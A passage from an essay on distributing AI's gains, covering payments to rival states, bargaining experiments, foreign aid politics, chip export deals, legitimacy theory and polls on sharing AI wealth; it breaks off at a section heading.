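Of these features, the cost of creating a threat matters most for whether payment attracts newcomers. Someone who builds a programme only to sell it may not be bought out, so the price has to make up for that risk. If a convincing frontier programme cost $20 billion and the leader bought out one newcomer in four, the price would have to exceed $80 billion for entry to be profitable on average. If the programme cost $1 billion, the price would only have to exceed $4 billion. Matching a given level of AI gets cheaper over time, which makes entry easier, but a programme that only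 matches last year's model is also a weaker threat.

If the possible claimants are few and known, the payer can refuse to add new ones. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund does not pay to convert factories built after 25 July 1995, so nobody can gain by opening a new one and asking for money. Refusing carries little risk for the Fund's members because one extra factory does little harm. A leader in AI might find it much harder to turn away a latecomer whose programme could cause a catastrophe.

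Spreading the payments over time gives the recipient a reason to keep the deal, but only if the payer can detect cheating. North Korea received oil every year, but its deal had no routine inspections that could have found hidden enrichment. Regular payments also give the recipient repeated chances to ask for more. A fixed schedule, with penalties for either side if it breaks it, would reduce the temptation to ask.

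### What would settle the question for AI

The most useful evidence would show whether new entrants start frontier programmes in order to be bought out. A rise in the number of programmes would prove little, because many governments already want their own AI to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. A government seeking a buyout would probably behave differently. It might show off its data centres but do little research, offer to stop before anyone asked, and lose interest in the programme if the leader refused to pay.

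A closing date would make it clearer whether payments attract threats. Suppose a fund would pay only states whose programmes existed before a certain day. If states announced many programmes just before that day and then stopped, the money was probably attracting them. If programmes kept appearing at the old rate among states that could never qualify, something else was driving them. A surprise announcement would work best, since advance notice would encourage states to start programmes in time to qualify.

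Researchers would also need to follow the states that received payments. If a rival stopped its most dangerous work, accepted the same terms at each renewal and spent the money on something else, that would count heavily against the refusal view. Demands that rose after every payment would support it, unless the rival had become more capable for other reasons. Where technology is shared, researchers would need to check whether a laggard that receives it tests its systems for longer before deploying them, as the desperate laggard does in the race model, or speeds up because it now has a chance of winning.

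## What people without leverage receive

Even if paying rivals encourages no new threats, it leaves less money for people who cannot threaten anyone. They depend on the goodwill of a leader who chooses to help them, or of another claimant with leverage who insists on it. Economists have tested both possibilities in laboratory experiments with small sums. The history of foreign aid shows what rich governments do when much more money is involved.

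### One player with a veto and one without

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept a few cents, but in one American experiment with $10, responders rejected offers of 30% or less at least half the time.

Güth and van Damme (1993), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, added a bystander with no say to the ultimatum game. The players were 216 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The proposer divided 120 points among all three players, with at least 5 for each, and if the responder said no, all three got nothing. When the responder could see the whole proposal, proposers in the later rounds kept about 70 points and gave the responder about 40 and the bystander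 about 10. When responders could see only their own share, the bystander's share fell almost to the minimum.

In the sessions where players rotated through different versions of the game, responders who saw the whole proposal rejected only 1 of 108. In the whole experiment, Güth and van Damme found no rejection that they could attribute to the bystander's low share. This doesn't prove that responders were indifferent to the bystander, because a rejection would also have taken those 10 points from the bystander.

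In another version, responders saw only the bystander's share. Proposers then gave the bystander more and the responder almost nothing. Responders rejected 18 of 108 proposals in the rotating sessions, apparently because they used the bystander's share to judge how greedy the proposer had been. So bystanders gained from having their share visible, even though no one cared about them. A state negotiating over AI, however, would know its own share and would not need to judge greed from the bystander's.

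In *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000), the proposer divided $15. If the responder rejected the division, the proposer and responder got nothing, but the bystander got a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. In another session, the bystander lost $10 instead.

The bystander's payoff made little difference to responders' decisions. Responders rejected 21% of offers when the bystander would get nothing, 22% when the bystander would get $12, and 14% when the bystander would lose $10. The lower rate in the session with the $10 loss was not statistically significant once Kagel and Wolfe controlled for the size of the offers, but that session had only 21 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect. Responders mainly cared about their own share. In the sessions without losses, they rejected 80% of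 offers below $2.50 and 12% of the rest.

Even so, bystanders did much better than in the Dutch experiment, typically receiving about 27% of the money rather than 8%. The median proposal gave $7 to the proposer and $4 to each of the others. This is probably because proposers did not know which of the other two would have the veto, and 71% of proposals treated them equally. Because low offers were often rejected, a proposer who offered $4 to each of the others could expect to earn $6.24, while one who offered $1 to each could expect $1.95.

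A leader in AI would have a similar reason to share widely if it could not tell which countries might later disrupt its plans. It usually can tell, because few countries could build a frontier programme. Malawi, for example, is very unlikely to build one.

### Gifts from people who could keep everything

In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another, who has no veto. Christoph Engel's 2011 survey of more than a hundred experiments found that dictators gave away 28% on average. Over a third gave nothing, and about a sixth gave half. Need seems to make people more generous. In a 1996 experiment by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, students gave about 11% to an anonymous fellow student but 31% to the American Red Cross.

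A powerless player gets 28% of the money from a dictator, who divides it alone, but only 8% from a proposer who must also satisfy a player with a veto. The person dividing the money keeps 72% in the first case and 58% in the second. On these figures, more of the veto holder's share comes from the powerless player (20 points) than from the proposer (14 points). The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in their players and rules, but it suggests that when a powerful claimant takes a share, the powerless can lose more than the person dividing the money.

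Dictators are also less generous when they can take money as well as give it. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a page in a database of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's survey in 2014 and confirmed its results with one important exception. Engel had found that the option to take made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it made a substantial one. In a 2007 experiment by John List, about 70% of dictators gave something when they could only give, but only about a third did when they could also take a dollar from the other player.

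Who has the money first also matters. In a pooled comparison of 39 experiments, dictators left the other player 35.5% of the money when that player had it first, but gave away only 27.5% when they had it first themselves. If governments behave at all like this, poor countries would do better to own part of the AI industry early than to wait for donations from it.

### How rich countries distribute aid

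Foreign aid is the nearest thing to a dictator game between countries. *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024) reviews decades of research on who gets aid and what it achieves. The main rich donors gave at least $200 billion in 2022. Poorer countries receive only slightly more on average. Each year from 1960 to 2013, the poorest fifth of countries received between 1.7% and 5.3% of all aid. These percentages somewhat overstate donors' neglect, because many of the poorest countries are small and many poor people live in middle-income countries such as India. Still, a 2002 study by Paul Collier and David Dollar estimated that aid would lift nearly twice as many people out of poverty if donors allocated it according to the number of poor people in each country.

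Donors sometimes give to poor countries for reasons other than need. Influence over a poor government costs less than influence over a richer one, and some donors hope to reduce migration.

Alesina and Dollar (2000), in *Who gives foreign aid to whom and why?*, concluded that political and strategic considerations shaped aid as much as the recipients' needs and policies did. Their earlier working paper had made the stronger claim of "much more than". Former colonies and political allies received notably more aid. Countries that became more democratic also received more, which suggests that donors reward some things besides loyalty.

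The clearest evidence that leverage attracts aid comes from the UN Security Council. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot immediately stand again. A seat gives a poor country a valuable vote without making it any poorer, so economists can separate the effect of leverage from the effect of need. Kuziemko and Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) found that when a developing country joins the council, its aid from the United States rises by 59% and its development aid from the UN rises by 8%.

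Aid rose further in years when the Security Council had important votes, and it fell back almost as soon as a country left the council, when its problems were presumably much the same. This counts against the more innocent explanations that Kuziemko and Werker considered, such as that a seat lets a country draw attention to its problems. Most of the extra UN money came from UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence. Members can also lose aid, as Yemen did when it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

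A seat on the Security Council lets a country withhold its vote, but doesn't give it the ability to attack anyone. The results are therefore stronger evidence that governments pay for cooperation than that they pay off threats. They also show how quickly the money can stop when a country loses its leverage.

People without leverage can do little when a donor stops giving. In January 2025, the US government froze most of its foreign aid. It exempted emergency food for people in need and military aid to Israel and Egypt, which serves strategic aims. By July it had closed USAID, its main aid agency, and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department.

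It is harder to show that political motives make aid less useful to the people who do receive it. In one study that Dreher and colleagues review, aid that followed need was associated with faster economic growth, and other aid with slower growth. In another, aid did less for growth while the recipient was on the Security Council. World Bank projects approved during a country's term on the council were less likely to earn good evaluations, but only if the country was in an economic crisis. By contrast, Chinese aid to the home regions of African leaders was no less effective than other Chinese aid.

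Dreher and colleagues call this evidence mixed. They add that such tests could easily miss a real effect, since only part of the aid to a politically important country has a political motive. A clinic can treat patients whether the donor built it out of sympathy or to win a vote. The poor may lose more because donors build so many clinics elsewhere.

International organisations pay more attention to poverty than individual governments do, so a pooled AI fund might reach the poor better than separate national gifts. But UNICEF gives extra money to Security Council members, which suggests that politics would still have some influence on a pooled fund.

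### Who has received AI resources

In 2025 and 2026, the United States allowed large quantities of advanced chips to go to countries that had money or something else it wanted. In May 2025, President Trump and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, mostly for American companies operating there. The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. American officials also argued that the Gulf states would turn to China if the United States refused to sell.

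That November, the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Microsoft planned to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and expected to spend $7.3 billion of that by the end of 2025.

China used its leverage more directly. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, during a trade war, it began requiring export licences for several of them, and some foreign factories ran short of magnets. In July, the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on magnets. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for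 the sales, so rare earths were not the only reason.

In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. China gained this access through its leverage, but Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying American chips, and few sales followed at first.

Buyers pay for the chips, and the favour is permission to buy them. The American AI Exports Program likewise helps companies sell their products. Schemes for poorer countries are much smaller, as the table shows.

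| Recipient | Announcement or proposal | What had followed | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE alone | Permission for G42 and Humain to buy 70,000 chips by November 2025 | Investment in the United States, and competition with China |
| China | Permission to buy H20 and later H200 chips | About $50 million of H20 sales from August to October 2025, and no H200 revenue by late February 2026 | The deal on rare earths, and dependence on American technology |
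| 130 innovators backed by Italy, Kenya and UNDP | 1.5 million hours of computing | Announced in February 2026 | Climate resilience, food security and local languages |
| Trainees from the Global South | 5,000 Chinese training places over five years | Announced in July 2026 | Help for developing countries |
| Developing countries in general | A UN-backed global AI fund of $3 billion | Still a proposal in February 2026 | Basic AI skills, data and computing power |

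The 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain, running continuously, could supply all 1.5 million hours in less than a day. At a summit in New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a fund for developing countries with a target of $3 billion, which he pointed out was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. The target for all developing countries combined is about a fifth of what Microsoft planned to spend in the UAE, which has around 11 million people.

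Leverage explains only part of this pattern. The Gulf states could also afford the chips and the electricity to run them, while a poor country could not have used the same export licence. Still, need by itself brought poor countries very little.

People without leverage do better when sharing costs the giver little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the modern three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin invented at the Swedish carmaker Volvo in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the design has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. An AI model that anyone can download is shared in a similar way. However, a carmaker could fit a seat belt cheaply in any car, while running a large model takes expensive hardware that the poorest people do not have.

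### Bargaining power for the worst off

Some people conclude that the poor should stop relying on goodwill. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write about what they call the Global Majority, most of the world outside the rich Western countries. They admire appeals to global justice but think these appeals barely influence decisions. Recipients of foreign aid can often turn to another donor, but few countries besides the United States and China can supply advanced AI.

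Wiaterek and Snoeij look for "champions", countries with enough leverage to make demands. Their main candidate is India, which they describe as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. India could demand access to frontier models and the means to develop its own. They also suggest regional alliances and want researchers to work out what bargaining power each country has.

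A champion of people without leverage may bargain only for itself. In laboratory experiments, players with a veto did nothing for the bystander. India could similarly accept cheap computing for its own companies in return for dropping everyone else's demands. The ozone fund worked better because nearly every developing country was eligible for the help that India and China won. A champion is most useful to others when it bargains for a rule that also covers them.

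Countries could also buy AI services together. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines through a joint fund since the late 1970s, which gets small countries lower prices than they could negotiate alone. This works if the seller would rather accept a low price than lose the sale. Extra users cost an AI company little, so a bloc of forty countries might get a large discount on subscriptions by threatening to choose a competitor.

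Joint purchasing helps buyers much less when the product is scarce. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the international programme COVAX planned to supply two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, partly by pooling many countries' orders. It delivered fewer than half of them by then, because rich countries had already reserved much of the supply and India restricted exports. The same could happen with advanced chips. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to American companies, losing an African bloc's order would not reduce its sales.

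Dennis and colleagues list equity in AI companies as another way to share the proceeds. A government with no money to invest might get shares in exchange for, say, land, electricity, minerals or access to its market. Botswana did this with diamonds. It was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, and its government later negotiated a half share of the main mining company and 15% of its partner, the diamond firm De Beers. The income helped to pay for schools and roads, and Botswana is now a middle-income country.

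Most poor countries have nothing that AI companies want as much as De Beers wanted diamonds. They would have to receive their shares as a gift or under a treaty, so they would again depend on goodwill. But donors might need to be generous only once, whereas aid requires them to be generous every year.

### When work stops being leverage

Workers in rich countries already have some leverage. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers shut ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Because the ports still needed their labor, they were able to win a 62% pay rise over six years and, in their final contract, limits on the use of new automated machinery.

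In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn that AI could take this kind of leverage away from almost everyone. They compare this to the "resource curse" of countries that grow rich from oil but leave their people poor. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need for skilled taxpayers, so it has less reason to fund schools or listen to its citizens. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate more senior work. If profits and tax revenue came from AI instead of workers, companies and governments would have much less reason to invest in people.

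Governments currently depend heavily on workers. In OECD countries, most of which are rich, personal income tax and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. AI could gradually replace people as workers, officials, soldiers and artists, without a sudden takeover or a hostile machine. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people in the others. For example, a government that depended on taxes from AI companies would have reason to protect those companies, which could spend part of their profits lobbying for weaker rules. A country that kept people in these roles for their benefit might fall behind its competitors.

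Neither of these works shows how fast this would happen, and the comparison with oil is disputable. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals does not generally make countries more authoritarian over the long run. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it now saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Retired people do not work either, yet they receive some of the largest payments rich countries make. They have votes, and many workers expect to retire.

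The right to vote may itself be a result of earlier leverage. In a 2000 article, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites in Western Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. Promises of higher spending would not have been enough, since the elites could have broken them once the danger passed. The vote was harder to take back, and it continued to protect people who were no longer able to revolt. If that is right, workers who still have leverage should use it to win lasting rights or shares rather than payments that someone must renew each year.

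### New threats and missing gains

Leverage for the poor could make an agreement harder to reach. In the earlier fund of 100, the cheapest stable scheme left the leader with 30 and the poor region with nothing. If the region could secure 25 by refusing to cooperate, perhaps because another supplier had offered it a good deal, the leader would have to pay it 25 and would keep 5. But if the region could secure 35, the fund would be too small to keep everyone in.

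Some kinds of leverage are also more dangerous than others. Countries that jointly buy AI services from a competitor reduce the leader's sales, but if they learn to sabotage data centres, everyone is in more danger. Those who want to strengthen the poor can favour joint purchasing and shares over anything that makes it easier to do harm, although the two are not always easy to separate. A joint refusal to export an essential mineral could stop production in countries that had no part in the dispute. Access to powerful AI, which Wiaterek and Snoeij want India to be able to demand, could also help a government carry out cyberattacks.

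Another objection is that governments may not pass the gains on to their poor. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries, yet most Congolese live in extreme poverty. A 2022 study by Jørgen Juel Andersen and colleagues found that when the World Bank paid money to 22 countries that depended heavily on aid, their citizens' and companies' deposits in offshore tax havens rose by about 7.5% of the amount. That is a serious loss, but this kind of theft does not account for most of the money.

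Aid can miss the poor even when officials are honest. In a study of 17 African countries that Dreher and colleagues cite, regions with more of the richest people received more aid from the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The researcher also surveyed World Bank project leaders, who said that aid worked better in poorer or more remote places but that they avoided those places because projects there were harder to carry out. An AI fund could easily repeat this pattern by putting its computers in capital cities, which have reliable power and trained engineers.

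A donor that pays for one thing may free the government to spend its own money on another. In one recent study, foreign aid slightly raised military spending, but aid from donors that often bypass the recipient's government did not. Some Chinese health aid replaced projects that would have happened anyway, while World Bank aid reduced child deaths. Dreher and colleagues attribute the difference partly to China's deliberate policy of letting recipient governments decide how to use its money.

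A sharing fund could instead pay people directly. In 2020, the government of Togo and the charity GiveDirectly sent cash by mobile phone to more than 100,000 people in poor rural areas. Researchers used machine learning on phone records and satellite images to estimate who was poorest. The method was quick and needed few officials, but it could not reach people without a phone number. It also needed the government's cooperation, so a ruler who wanted a share of the money could have blocked the payments.

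## Whether accommodating the powerful undermines legitimacy

A sharing scheme needs people to comply, including those who think their share is too small. The leader's taxpayers must keep paying, the rival's engineers must leave their computers switched off, and poor countries must accept rules they did little to write. Force or money can secure some of this compliance, but a scheme is much easier to run if people also think they ought to comply. Critics fear that paying the powerful, even when it keeps the peace, makes a scheme lose this support or no longer deserve it.

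An arrangement is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a right to people's compliance, and in the sociological sense if people believe it does. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, study the sociological kind, which they define as the belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately. An arrangement can have either kind of legitimacy without the other, since propaganda can make a cruel government popular and people may hate a fair court.

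Legitimacy is also a less demanding standard than justice. A voter who thinks a new tax is unjust may still accept that she ought to pay it, because a properly elected parliament passed it. So even if shares based on the power to threaten are unjust, a scheme that includes some of them might be legitimate.

### Peace that depends on the balance of power

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argues that a settlement based only on the parties' interests is a "mere modus vivendi", a way of living together that lasts only while circumstances favour it. His example is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. They choose terms that neither would gain by breaking, and both know this. But each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

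Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century were in a similar position. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other.

Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs support the same principles of justice for their own moral reasons. One person might support religious freedom because of her faith and another because he agrees with John Stuart Mill about individuality. The test is whether each group would keep supporting the principles if it grew strong enough to do without them. Rawls later called this "stability for the right reasons", a phrase quoted in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*.

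A payment that depends only on a rival's power fails this test. The leader would want to pay less if a breakthrough put it further ahead, and the rival would demand more if it caught up. Neither has accepted a principle that gives it a reason to keep to the old terms, and in AI the balance of power can shift within months.

Self-interest can sometimes support a lasting peace. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that parties accept losing an election because they expect a chance to win later, which they might lose by revolting. Such a bargain can survive many changes of government. It would give much less protection in an AI race if the winner never had to compete again.

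### Order before justice

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that Rawls gave morality too much priority over politics. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) argues that the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation, because people cannot settle any other political question without them. Williams remarks that people who have what Rawls calls a "mere" modus vivendi are already lucky.

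A legitimate state must do more than keep order. Under what Williams calls the Basic Legitimation Demand, it must also offer a justification of its power to everyone over whom it claims authority. The state's ability to hurt people does not justify its power over them, and their agreement does not count if the state coerced them into it.

Williams's example of failure is ancient Sparta's treatment of the Helots, the people it had enslaved. Spartan officials regarded them as enemies, and in at least one period renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. Williams sees this as warfare inside a state's borders. If a state does claim authority over people but leaves them with almost no protection, it can't give them a reason not to revolt.

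Some critics reply that the demand is itself a moral principle, which Williams has smuggled into a theory meant to put politics first. Williams answers that the demand comes from the purpose of politics, since a state that terrorises people has become part of the problem it exists to solve. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall 2015) also defends him against the charge. Whether the demand is moral or political, a sharing scheme may put peace first, but its defenders must be able to offer some justification to the people it disadvantages for the sake of that peace.

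*Political legitimacy and modus vivendi* (Horton, 2018) gives a more favourable account of the settlements that Rawls distrusted. In a modus vivendi, everyone settles for an arrangement they can live with rather than the one they think best. They may accept it for moral reasons as well as selfish ones, and it may last a long time. Accepting it means treating decisions made under it as authoritative, even those one thinks are wrong.

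Horton excludes one kind of reason for accepting a settlement, serious direct threats, because he thinks these lead to tyranny or oppression. He admits that it's often unclear what counts as coercion. His view could support a deal in which a rival gives up an AI programme it was free to pursue and the leader compensates it for the lost opportunity, but not one that the leader accepts only because the rival has threatened to destroy the leader's data centres.

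Willing acceptance may not be enough for legitimacy either. Gentile makes this objection to a related theory by the philosopher David McCabe in *Modus vivendi liberalism, practice-dependence and political legitimacy*, using the example of a caste system. Even if such a system ran without open coercion, a political theory would still have to explain why people should value living under it. Similarly, a poor country might accept a few dollars per person from an AI fund because nobody had offered more, so its acceptance would not show that the terms were good.

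### Bargains to refuse

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit accepts that people may give up a good deal of justice for peace. The one exception is an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one that systematically treats people with cruelty and humiliation. He calls such an agreement rotten and argues that nobody should ever make one. One of his examples is the 1945 Yalta agreement to return Soviet citizens to Stalin, many of them against their will. Some of the people Britain and the United States sent back were shot or put in labour camps.

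Margalit's test rules out very little. Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed more demanding standards for global institutions in a 2006 article, though they still asked for less than full justice. On their account, a legitimate institution:

- has the continuing consent of democratic states;
- does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights;
- provides benefits that its members could not get as well from a feasible alternative;
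- broadly keeps to its own stated goals and procedures.

A legitimate institution must release enough information for outsiders to check its conduct and challenge its aims. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that a weak state's consent may not be fully voluntary, because stronger states can leave it worse off if it refuses.

### A rival state and a domestic faction

Compensating a rival state for forgoing a race could meet these standards if the deal binds only the two sides and makes a catastrophe less likely. Much depends on what the leader hands over. Unlike money for cancer research, a surveillance system that helps the rival's government find and imprison members of a minority would make the deal rotten in Margalit's sense.

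The standards become harder to meet if the leader and the rival also forbid everyone else to build frontier AI. Countries such as Brazil and India would have to obey a rule they had not agreed to, so they would need a way to challenge it and probably a share of the gains. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones to accept policies against their own interests. Consent obtained through such pressure would do little to make the rule legitimate.

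Paying a domestic faction not to seize power is harder to defend than paying a rival state to stop its AI programme. The rival state has usually made no promise to stop, but a country's generals already have a duty to obey its laws. If they ask for money not to stage a coup, they are charging for something they are obliged to do anyway.

When democracy returned to Chile in 1990, the country reached a modus vivendi with people who could have overthrown the elected government. General Augusto Pinochet, whose dictatorship had killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people, stayed on as army commander until 1998. The armed forces also kept their legal right to 10% of the state copper company's export revenue. Elected governments gradually took back more control, and in 2019 Chile abolished the copper payment.

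In a July 1999 peace agreement, Sierra Leone's government granted an amnesty to the rebel leader Foday Sankoh, whose forces had cut off civilians' hands. It also gave him the rank of vice-president and made him chairman of a commission overseeing the country's diamonds. But the following May, his forces took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage.

Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the difference between them matters for AI. Chile's soldiers accepted an elected government that could slowly reduce their privileges, whereas Sankoh gained influence over a source of war funding while his army was still in the field. If a security service threatened to take over with the help of military AI, a government that paid it and left it in sole control of those systems would repeat Sierra Leone's mistake.

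### The hush-money charge

Payments to displaced workers are easier to justify because these workers have lost their livelihoods, and most of them threaten nothing worse than a strike or a hostile vote. The main complaint about these payments is that they cheat the people who receive them.

Futurism calls technology leaders' proposed monthly cheques "hush money for a future they're building without our consent". LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* argues that technology leaders present job losses as inevitable and leave the state to cover the costs through taxes and basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In its account, ownership of the technology and data remains concentrated, and citizens never decide how automation should proceed or who should benefit.

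Some people making these proposals openly fear a backlash. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports Amodei's warning about a tax "designed by a mob" and similar concerns at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026), anger at AI, including an April attack on the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, has intensified the debate over who should own AI wealth. Under a voluntary framework associated with President Trump and OpenAI, AI companies would donate shares to the federal government. Industry sources guess the stakes would be 1% to 5%.

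The best answer to the charge is that a payment everyone receives by law, unlike hush money, does not depend on their silence. Recipients can still strike or vote for slower automation, and a secure income makes that easier. The LPE Project itself accepts that basic income could help displaced workers. The charge is much stronger against a company that pays at its own discretion and could stop if people complained.

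In the 1880s, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in Germany, largely to draw workers away from socialism, while the government suppressed socialist meetings and newspapers. The socialists' share of the vote nevertheless rose from 6% in 1881 to 20% in 1890. The insurance outlasted both Bismarck and his motive, and Germans now regard it as a right. Rawls also allows that people may first accept an arrangement as a modus vivendi and later come to support it for moral reasons.

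Paying workers only partly answers the objection that accommodating the powerful undermines legitimacy. Payments can replace lost wages, but they can't give workers a say in decisions that others have already made. To answer the objection fully, a government would also have to offer workers votes or shares.

### What makes people trust an institution

In late 2016, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read a sentence describing something good about an international organisation, such as that it held its meetings in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a sentence first. The survey covered the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

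| What participants read about the organisation | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| It strengthens democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| It makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| It gives members an equal say | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant, and fair outcomes mattered about as much as effectiveness. The effects were small for an 11-point scale, though a single sentence would probably not have a larger effect.

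The results for military conflict are the most relevant to paying a rival. In that area, only openness and support for democracy clearly raised confidence. Equal benefits clearly raised confidence in the IMF but not in the UN's security work. People may care less about equal shares when an organisation's job is to prevent war, but each separate test used less data and could have missed a modest effect.

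In another survey experiment, in May 2019, about 2,000 people in Germany and 2,000 in the United States rated their confidence in invented organisations from 1 to 9. Confidence was 0.63 points higher among Germans and 0.55 higher among Americans when citizens had a say than when only powerful countries did. Benefiting all countries equally, instead of some more than others, raised confidence by 0.37 points among Germans and 0.32 among Americans. This suggests that letting the powerful make all the decisions could reduce support for a scheme more than giving them larger shares would.

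Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Participants also preferred international to national regulation, but only by about three points. Americans had no clear preference between the two, and Chinese participants preferred national regulation. A deal between the American and Chinese governments might therefore win support as a safety measure, though the preference for safety among Chinese participants was too weak to be statistically significant. Being international would not help the deal much in either country.

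These experiments, and the surveys reviewed in *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026), show that people care about both process and results. But no participant in the experiments was told that an organisation was paying somebody who had threatened it, so the experiments do not show how much support an organisation would lose by paying a rival.

### Who people think should share AI's gains

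Polls on AI's gains favour sharing them with everyone or with those in need. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about an imagined global fund. If the fund had to choose where to start, 64% of respondents would choose the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty. Once the fund was operating worldwide, 69% would want a large representative council to run it.

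When the Collective Intelligence Project also asked why AI's benefits should be shared, the most popular answer, with 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, which is close to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about the tree of knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. But the participants all had internet access and two-thirds were under 35, so the poll is weak evidence of what the world's poorest people want.

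In the United States, 65% of people think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create, according to Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. The share is 75% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 69% would support making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

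Support looks weaker when people choose from a list. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could select any of seven policies. A tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend was the most popular, but only 40% selected it.

Americans disagree about what form help should take. Cash was the first choice of most groups in Just Capital's poll, while the youngest adults leaned towards public ownership, shares and retraining. Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes that voters want protection and fair rules more than cheques. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a poll in which nearly 60% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI over giving American technology companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world.

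The American questions are about sharing among Americans. Someone who wants a dividend from OpenAI may not want to send part of it to Malawi, and may be even less willing to send part of it to China.

### Whether to admit the reason for paying

A government that pays a rival to keep the peace could say so openly or call the payment something else. Rawls thinks principles of justice and the reasons for them should be available to all citizens. Even a modus vivendi needs some openness, because each side has to know that the other would gain nothing by cheating. Buchanan and Keohane also require an institution to keep to its stated goals. A fund that claimed to serve all of humanity but spent most of its money on rivals would fail this test, and would probably lose public support once people found out.

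However, secrecy has helped keep the peace. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. His aides hid the second promise for years, partly because it would have looked like abandoning an ally under threat. The concession helped avoid nuclear war, but hiding it left many Americans believing that firmness alone had worked.

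People might not believe a company that gave only noble reasons for sharing. In Verasight's June survey, 43% of participants thought that AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, while only 9% thought the proposals were genuine attempts to protect the public. To test whether the source of a proposal matters, Verasight also told a random group of participants that Senator Bernie Sanders was behind the stock transfer. Support was 64% in that group and 69% in the other. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could explain the difference.

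Openly paying people not to carry out threats may encourage more threats, and workers may resent hearing that a payment is meant to keep them quiet. A fund could reduce both problems by publishing separate accounts of what it pays for restraint, what it pays for contributions, and what it gives based on need. The public could then see what each payment was for and when it would end, and the poor could see whether payments to other groups were reducing their share.

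### When those left out cause trouble

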